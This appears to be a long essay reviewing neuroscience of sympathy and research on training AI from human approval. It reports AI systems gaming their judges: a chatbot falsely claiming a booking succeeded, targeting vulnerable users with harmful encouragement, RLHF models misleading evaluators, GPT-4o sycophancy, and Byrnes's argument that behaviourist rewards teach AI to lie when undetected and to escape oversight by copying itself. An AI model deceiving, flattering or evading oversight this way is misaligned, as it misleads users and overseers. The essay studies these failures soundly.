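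Nick Bostrom discussed a similar process, which he called value accretion, in *Superintelligence* (2014). People begin with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and with dispositions to acquire more from experience. Someone who loves a friend wants that friend's well-being for its own sake, although DNA doesn't contain the concepts "person" and "well-being". Genes build a brain that will form both concepts in ordinary human surroundings. Some innate mechanism must then attach value to them, and not to equally learnable concepts such as "corkscrew". Bostrom doubted that engineers could easily copy this mechanism, because evolution presumably fitted it to the human brain. In a different kind of mind, a similar mechanism might produce quite different values.

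### Byrnes's theory of sympathy and approval

Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's plan, has tried to identify this mechanism. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, amygdala and a few other areas contain learning algorithms that start out nearly blank. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain fixed circuits, which include dozens of innate drives.

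The drives train learned value estimates. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a standard example of how this works. A mouse hears a sound (s) and then receives cheese (s′). The error in its estimate is:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here r is the reward and V is the estimated value. If both estimates start at 0 and the cheese gives a reward of 1, δ is 1 and the estimate for the sound rises. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles δ, so this part of the theory has good support.

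It is harder to explain how a brain comes to find another person's happiness rewarding. The cortex learns its own concepts, and they carry no labels that a fixed circuit could read. Nothing marks one pattern of activity as "my friend is in pain". Byrnes proposes that the brain gets around this in five steps:

1. Fixed circuits detect other people crudely, from faces, voices or the way they walk. A similar circuit detects scuttling spiders.
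2. A learned predictor finds the thoughts that tend to accompany this detection. Someone who hears that there is a spider behind them gets nervous without seeing it. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can trigger the person detector.
3. Other predictors learn to connect ideas of feelings with the person's own feelings, such as the idea of stress with being stressed.
4. When the person detector responds, attention briefly leaves the person's own body. If the idea of stress is active at that moment, it probably concerns the other person, so the fixed circuits receive a reading of how that person seems to feel.
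5. The fixed circuits convert the reading into reward.

In simplified form, the last step is:

reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, a is how important the encounter feels, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a close friend (f = 1, a = 2) seems miserable (p = −3), the reward is −6, so cheering the friend up brings relief. If the person is an enemy instead (f = −1), the same misery gives a reward of +6.

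In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he sorts the results into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy | Approval reward: I want them to like me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks one circuit produces all four. The person detector responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. So the circuit often responds to other people's feelings when those feelings are about oneself, which leads people to learn to want approval.

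*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that approval reward has wide effects. Imagining a friend's admiration gives a faint version of the reward for receiving it, and Byrnes guesses that some people imagine such admiration 10,000 times a day. He calls the resulting feeling pride, and thinks it helps explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Knowing that nobody will find out does not immediately remove the discomfort of breaking a norm, just as knowing that a spider is in a sealed box does not immediately remove the fear.

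### Why people do not unlearn sympathy

An ordinary learning system would have trouble staying sympathetic towards people it cannot see. Suppose that time spent with Anna has trained her friend's predictor to give the thought "Anna is in pain" a value of −10. Anna then moves abroad. Whenever her friend thinks about her pain, there is no face or voice to detect, so the fixed circuits return 0. If the predictor corrected a tenth of its error each time, its value would be about −1.2 after 20 such thoughts and −0.05 after 50, by which point Anna's friend would have stopped caring.

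*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) suggests that the brain prevents this by updating the predictor only when a person is physically present. The rest of the time, the predictor keeps working but does not learn, so the value stays at −10. Byrnes illustrates the result with an offer from an all-powerful being. If you press a button, your spouse gets a small bubble tea, a distant planet of happy aliens is destroyed, and nobody will ever know. Most people would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

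Chicks do something similar when they stop imprinting after a sensitive period, but Hibbard's machine and the household robot keep learning from every smile they detect. A designer could copy the pause in learning without copying the rest of the brain, but would have to decide which experiences the machine should learn from.

### How good is the evidence?

Byrnes says he is confident about the fixed detectors and the learned predictors, and less confident about each later step. The neurons that would represent "friend" and "enemy" are hypothetical. He guesses that they are two of the hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus. He posted a third version of the theory as a preprint in May 2026.

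Animal experiments give the theory some support. Ding Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that separate groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus respond to isolation and to reunion, so at least one social need seems to have its own innate circuit. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and released trapped rats only if they were friendly towards them. But he points out that a simpler mechanism could explain both results. Rats might squeak when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. In that case, a rat's kindness would depend on a sensory reward predicate, which would support Hibbard's view.

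Commenters raised several cases that the theory does not obviously cover, such as compassion for a wounded enemy and guilt about things that nobody will discover. Byrnes answered that a person can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, and that guilt may reflect a lingering sense that someone could find out. Another commenter doubted that approval reward could explain why people started punishing those who break norms, since punishment earns approval only where people already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes agreed that something else had to come first, and suggested ordinary anger at people who get in one's way.

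These answers are plausible, but the first commenter noted that the model seemed to gain new parts as the discussion went on. They proposed testing it by measuring activity in people's brow and cheek muscles while they thought about a rival's good and bad points. Byrnes candidly replied that he could easily explain either result. This is a serious weakness, because a theory that fits every outcome gets no support from any of them. His account is best read as a possible mechanism, detailed enough for engineers to learn from, not as an established description of the brain.

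### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Rewards based on smile counts, heart rates or exam results are behaviourist, as is the score a reward model gives a chatbot's answer. The social rewards in his theory are not behaviourist, because they also depend on what the person is thinking. Someone who considers betraying a friend can feel bad before doing anything, even if the friend would never know.

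*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. Byrnes's central point is that a behaviourist penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught.

Suppose the household robot earns 5 points for an honest answer, 8 for a lie that nobody detects and −20 for one that somebody does. If q is the chance of detection, a lie earns on average:

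8(1 − q) − 20q = 8 − 28q

When q is 0.95, lying earns −18.6, so the robot quickly learns not to lie carelessly. But lying earns more than honesty whenever q is below 3/28, or about 11%. Raising the penalty to 200 points lowers this threshold to about 1.4% but doesn't remove it. A robot that can estimate q will therefore earn more by lying when it is safe than by never lying.

Designers might respond by staging tempting opportunities and punishing the robot whenever it takes one. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which escape attempts fail without making him want freedom any less.

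He adds that an AI could advance almost any goal by secretly copying itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because training does not find every strategy that would raise reward. Turner's view that training need not produce a desire for reward is another reason to doubt the argument.

One commenter argued that training rewards actions over a limited period, so it would reinforce a plan to seize power only if the plan paid off within that period. Byrnes replied that people make plans that span far longer than anything they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The commenter also objected that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes rewrote part of his essay in response, but maintained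 that occasional successes would still teach the AI to want to escape, even if it never got the chance.

Another commenter asked why the argument would not also apply to rewards that depend on thoughts. If a detector inside the machine rewards sincere intentions, the machine might learn to produce whatever internal pattern triggers the detector. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that a reward for curiosity also depends on the system's internal state but makes the problem worse. This objection limits what engineers can learn from the human case, because a capable machine might be able to study the detector that monitors its thoughts, while people cannot inspect or rewrite their own hypothalamus.

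### An experiment with coupled rewards

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested a very simple form of sympathy in simulated agents. They based their first task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy becomes low with probability 0.1, and it stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

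The Possessor has a drive, D, which measures how far it is from a comfortable state. D is −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, when its energy is high, and −ln(0.05), or about 3, when its energy is low. Its reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, which they had first studied in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024):

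| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | D_possessor | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | D_possessor | Rarely shares |
| Affective empathy | No | D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner | Shares often, whether or not the Partner needs food |
| Full empathy | Yes | D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner | Shares mainly when the Partner needs food |

Over 20 runs in each condition, both agents survived for long periods only when the Possessor's drive included the Partner's.

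The immediate rewards explain why. When the Possessor has high energy, passing the food gives it a 10% chance of going hungry, an average loss of about 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Without coupling, it gets nothing in return, even if it can see that the Partner is starving. With coupling, feeding a hungry Partner lowers the combined drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, much more than the loss. If the Partner is already well fed, passing only protects it from a 10% chance of hunger. That protection is worth about 0.15, less than the loss, so the Possessor does better to eat. An agent that can see the Partner's energy can tell these two cases apart.

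Rewarding the fall in D also removes the incentive to harm someone and then relieve the harm, which a reward for smiles would create. An agent that let its Partner go hungry and then fed it would lose reward and then regain it, with no overall gain. A robot rewarded for smiles could gain reward by frightening its owner and then comforting her.

The same pattern appeared in two environments where agents could move. In one, an agent fetched food for a partner that had run out of energy and could no longer move.

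### Reading another agent's expression

In those experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level. No robot will know a person's energy level exactly, so Yoshida and Man also tested a version in which the Possessor had to infer it. In both agents, the same fixed network turned energy into a public "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expressions, then applied this decoder to the Partner's.

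In an environment where the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, the average number of steps before an episode ended was:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Sees the expression, with coupling | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Coupling again made the difference. Training the decoder clearly helped when the Possessor also saw the expression, but with coupling alone, the effect of training was within the margin of error. Even with an untrained, random decoder, the agents lasted much longer than they did without coupling. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and could not explain it.

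This is probably the closest experiment to Hibbard's proposal, since an agent learns to help another by reading its outward signs of distress. But its conditions are very favourable. Both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way, whereas people's faces are only a loose guide to their feelings, and a robot has no human face to learn from. The Partner cannot pretend, and the Possessor has no tape, photographs or drugs, so it can improve the Partner's expression only by feeding it. Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5 themselves. The experiment shows that concern for another agent can produce helpful behaviour once a programmer has built it in, and that merely knowing about the other's need does not. It does not show that such concern would develop from a simpler reward.

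### When human sympathy fails

Psychopathy is the clearest human example of knowing what others feel without caring. In a 2013 brain-imaging study, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed offenders with psychopathy films of hands hurting or caressing each other. Brain areas involved in sharing others' feelings responded less in the offenders than in other people, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked the offenders to empathise. They seemed able to share another person's feelings but less inclined to do so spontaneously.

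Byrnes speculates that many such people have unusually low physiological arousal, which would make the variable *a* small in his formula and weaken both sympathy and approval. If he is right, changing one innate setting can produce very different values in people who grow up in the same society. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 1.2% of adults have psychopathy by the strictest common measure. The other 99% or so are encouraging, but they all have nearly the same innate rewards, so they provide little evidence of what would happen to a machine whose rewards were only roughly similar.

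Sympathy also fails in people who have plenty of it. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant, sympathy reward gives people a reason to help, but also a reason to look away, much as the cleaning robot closes its eyes. Byrnes notes that people can also escape the discomfort by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or not really a person. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues report in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can promote the dehumanisation of other groups.

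Byrnes says that sympathy also gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to force the friend into an experience machine. He thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because other people would be appalled. If so, human decency depends on a balance between several drives, and a machine with only Hibbard's reward for happiness would lack the drive that restrains sympathy.

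### Drugs and likes

Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system without providing any of the things it evolved to reward. Many people become addicted, which suggests that human values are not secure against reward tampering. But many others refuse to try these drugs because they do not want to become addicted. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Both groups are altering their own reward system to protect their other goals.

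Byrnes classes this refusal of the drug as goal misgeneralisation, though it looks like good news for anyone hoping to build a machine that refuses to tamper with its reward. The drug would score high on the reward function but scores low on the learned value estimate, and the person acts on the estimate. A designer who had written the reward function carefully would be alarmed to see a machine override it in this way. The refusal is a success if the learned goals are better than the reward, but people naturally judge this by the goals they have learned.

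In de Font-Reaulx's more hopeful interpretation, a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, much as an image on the retina is evidence about distance. A drug's high is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. A machine that treated reward this way would have no reason to deceive itself. But de Font-Reaulx shows that learning can still fail if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is the only evidence about healthy food. Flattery would similarly mislead an agent that learned about human well-being only from smiles.

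Social media provides a more direct test, because a "like" is a simple sensory reward for posting. In 2021, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. The timing of the posts fitted a reinforcement learning model, as if people were trying to maximise their average rate of likes. In an experiment with 176 participants, changing the rate of likes changed how often people posted.

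Likes and shares can also change what people post. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and found that people whose outraged tweets attracted more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 participants supported the view that this feedback caused the later outrage. People also adjusted to the norms of their network, and likes made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common.

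These studies show that adults with a full set of innate drives and years of moral education will adjust their public behaviour to the number of likes they receive. The studies measured what people posted, so they do not show that likes changed anyone's deeper values. Likes provide the reward of social approval, but they are much easier to earn dishonestly than approval from friends who know a person well.

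Human values have also rarely been tested under the conditions that worry critics of Hibbard's proposal. Most people live among others of similar ability who can see through them, argue with them and stop them. Approval reward can work badly when someone becomes powerful enough to escape these checks. Byrnes observes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, both because they enjoy the praise and because others want to please someone important. A very capable machine that wanted approval could do the same.

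## What happened when machines were trained on human approval?

Researchers have trained machines on button presses, facial expressions, brain activity, simulated emotions and thumbs-up ratings. Some of the resulting systems became good at their tasks, while others learned to please the people judging them, sometimes in ways that were bad for those people.

### Teaching with a button

The computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone wanted people who could not program to be able to train a machine. In their TAMER method, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe an agent that learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in situation s. When the trainer gives feedback h, the agent adjusts the function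 to reduce its error:

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer gives no feedback, the agent learns nothing from that step, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later effects before pressing the button. Most reinforcement learning agents add up future rewards, but their TAMER agent looks only for immediate approval. It therefore has no reason to give up approval now to get more later, unlike the household robot, which spent 24 hours altering its owner.

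The method taught real skills. Knox and Stone reported in *TAMER* (2008) that agents playing Tetris cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to agents that learn with a deep neural network. People trained these agents to play the Atari game Bowling in 15 minutes, and most of the agents then outscored their trainers. A person can evidently teach a skill by judging it well, even without being very good at it. In both games, the score confirmed that the agents had improved at the task and not only at earning approval.

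### Reading faces

People tire of giving feedback by pressing buttons, and Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that trainers give plenty at first and very little later. They asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and recorded the visitors' faces. They told some visitors that their expressions would help train the agent, but only key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a busy museum.

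Li and colleagues later built a network that predicted the key presses from the recorded faces. In a simulation, an agent learned from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who thought their faces mattered, because those visitors exaggerated their expressions. Much of the useful signal was therefore deliberate, like the key presses.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) trained Sketch RNN, a program that draws common objects and animals, on reactions that people had not deliberately given as feedback. The program represents each drawing as a list of 128 numbers. They argued that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests, which is close to Hibbard's hope. In a pilot with seven people, ratings of the drawings correlated at 0.58 with expressions of contentment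 and at −0.58 with expressions of concentration, such as frowning.

Webcams then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict expressions from the 128 numbers, and another learned to change the numbers so that the predicted expressions became more positive. When 79 people compared drawings from the original and retrained programs, they preferred the retrained program's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times (62% to 38%). In a separate test, the retrained program's drawings also produced more amusement and less sadness.

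That is a real improvement from very little data. The new rhinoceroses usually looked like rhinoceroses, which many of the original ones didn't. But the new cats also had larger, smiling faces, and a smiling cat may just be an easy way to get a smile. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble.

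### Faces as evidence

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used faces differently. They showed 17 people a simple game in which a taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. They paid the observers in proportion to the taxi's score, so that the observers would care how it did, but did not tell them that the taxi might learn from their reactions.

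The observers' faces were hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Five did better than chance, but only one result was statistically significant. A neural network trained on the observers' reactions also ranked the objects significantly better than chance.

Cui and colleagues then tested the network live with ten new people. The taxi started with several possible rankings of the objects, used each observer's facial reactions to update the probability of each ranking, and drove according to the most probable one. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the ranking that ended up most probable led to the best possible driving. The network also transferred to a robot that sorted rubbish. When the researchers pooled the observers' reactions, the network's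 ranking of eight recorded attempts agreed fairly well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.70).

Beating a random driver is a weak test, and these observers did nothing but watch the taxi, whereas a household robot's owner would often be smiling at something else. Still, the design avoids one problem with smile points. The taxi used faces as evidence of which objects were valuable and earned nothing for the smiles themselves, so it had no incentive to make people smile.

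### Chatbots that looked for cheerful replies

Hibbard also wanted machines to listen for happiness in people's voices. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for it in what people typed. They collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies from conversations with more than 40 chatbots. They trained new chatbots on this fixed collection, rewarding positive sentiment, long conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbots for asking questions.

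Without constraints, the chatbots exploited the reward for questions. One asked a question in every message and always used the maximum length of 30 words or word fragments, producing nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues then penalised chatbots for moving too far from the original language model. These chatbots wrote sensible sentences and became more polite, supportive and cheerful.

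People rated the constrained chatbots higher than the unconstrained ones. Compared with the original model, the constrained chatbots got more positive reactions but not higher quality ratings.

Of the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained on a single reward, the one rewarded for a user reaction, positive sentiment, received the highest overall rating, 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on explicit ratings, in the form of upvotes and downvotes, received 13.0, probably because people rarely voted. The margins of error for the two scores overlapped.

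### Reading the brain's response to mistakes

When someone notices a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical signal called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it through electrodes on the scalp. In principle, a robot could learn from this signal without its user pressing anything or smiling.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. A decoder estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward based on 1 − p in addition to its task reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with only the basic task reward, which covered success and collisions,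 never succeeded. An arm with a detailed, hand-designed reward for following a good path succeeded in 54% of attempts.

In a second study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counted. They used the same 12 people's recordings, trained for longer and calculated the total reward as:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

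| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

A moderate weight on the brain signal helped, but at a weight of 0.5 the arm did worse than with no signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplified the signal's noise and made the arm too cautious. Suppose hovering safely gives a p of 0.3. At a weight of 0.5, the arm receives a reward of 0.1 for every step it hovers, so it may learn to keep hovering rather than risk a collision to finish the job.

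These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Success rates varied greatly between runs, and none of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. Both teams replayed old recordings in time with the simulation, but they do not explain how they matched a recorded reaction to a mistake by the arm. Without that match, the signal could not teach the arm about its own mistakes. The task reward defined success in both studies, so neither tested whether brain signals alone could specify a goal.

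### A simulated user's feelings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to comfort people. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user. Each simulated user had a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 estimated how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

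Wang and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if it ended with an emotion score below 10. They tested the model on emotional support, which it had trained on, and on ordinary chit-chat, which it had not. Their best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, produced these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: average score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
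| Emotional support: failures | 76% | 9% |
| Chit-chat: average score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Chit-chat: failures | 58% | 30% |

The first result put a small model close to the best commercial systems of the time. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. Training closed about 76% of the gap between the starting score and 100 in emotional support but only 39% in chit-chat, which suggests that some of the gain was specific to the training conversations. Even the chit-chat test used the same kind of simulator. The model scored 59.6 with a stricter simulated user that revealed less about its feelings.

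Models trained with a user who was harder to please did worse on the standard test and even on the strict one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this user gave the models too little positive feedback for them to discover what worked.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their model learned real empathy, partly because its scores did not simply rise with the length of its replies. That rules out length as the explanation for the scores, but not flattery. During training, the model came to give much more praise and what they call "deep empathy", while advice remained rare. The deep empathy category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model would have to invent.

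The model's scores for mathematics, programming and following instructions hardly changed, but none of these tests measured whether it told users the truth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, the Oxford researchers Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) retrained five models to give warmer replies. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so the stable scores in *RLVER* do not rule out the same problem.

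The Oxford study shows that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate, even when nobody intends it. It does not show that an emotion reward causes errors, because the models learned from examples of warm replies and not from a reward.

### Looking right to the judge

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents with a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. This method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to describe in a reward function. However, a person who deliberately rates a machine's work can still be fooled.

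OpenAI's account of the work also describes a failure. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The hand had tried many movements, and the evaluators approved of one that looked right, so it learned the trick without any concept of a camera or a person. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

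Language models have many more ways to look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a chatbot on people's ratings. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. People approved of more answers after the model was trained, but the answers were no more likely to be right. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and 18% on programming problems. The trained model became better at defending wrong answers and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple checks.

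Wen and colleagues used real people as evaluators, so their study is some of the most direct evidence against relying on human approval. The time limit made the evaluators easier to fool, but ordinary chatbot users rarely spend ten minutes checking an answer.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what might happen if developers trained a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They then trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process.

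In one set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool returned an error the users could not see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the dangers of a harmful activity that a user was considering.

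Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of their therapy conversations in which only 2% of users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A made-up example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 80% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones, while for vulnerable users the figures are 20% and 90%.

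| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Targeting vulnerable users with harmful encouragement raises overall approval by only 1.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement. But in conversations with those users, it raises approval from 20% to 90%. If the chatbot can tell vulnerable users from others, training strongly reinforces the behaviour where it does the most harm.

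Standard tests did not detect the problem. Models trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same as the original model on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests). Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved scores on some of the tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

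Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about its success and started discouraging users from booking. One reply asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Discouraging users gave them less to complain about and was harder for the filter to catch.

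When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A designer who read this reasoning would find expressions of concern for the user, but written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some users vulnerable, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The user descriptions also made vulnerability easy to spot, although the result held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The study shows that a chatbot can learn to target a small group if that group rewards manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it.

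### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

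A new signal can do this without changing the old one. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to users' ratings, the rewards are:

- honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w
- flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

When w is 0.2, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering answer scores 6.6. When w exceeds one third, the flattering answer scores higher, although the honest answer's lead on the primary signal is unchanged.

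Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new model and comparing their responses with other users'. The results looked good, but the tests measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

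OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Thumbs-up ratings may not have been the only cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem together. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret responses they first liked, but it won't correct bad advice that they remain pleased with.

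### People who like being flattered

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would have reinforced the replies that made people less willing to make amends.

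Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from the second half of 2025. One user tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether it would contradict itself.

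But the forum also included people who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. Noshin and colleagues argue that removing all such affirmation could be a mistake, and they are probably right that some of these people benefit from it. But these people may also be among the easiest to manipulate, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone was comforted or misled. Forum users are not typical of everyone who uses ChatGPT, so the study can't be used to estimate how common either group is.

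### Why some systems learned skills and others learned to please

Whether a system can win approval without doing the task well matters more than the type of sensor that records the approval. Pressing a button to approve of a bowling agent is much like clicking a thumbs-up for a chatbot, so the sensor does not explain why the first taught bowling and the second probably contributed to flattery. A bowling agent can affect its trainer only by bowling, but a chatbot addresses its judge directly and can win approval by changing what that person believes or how they feel.

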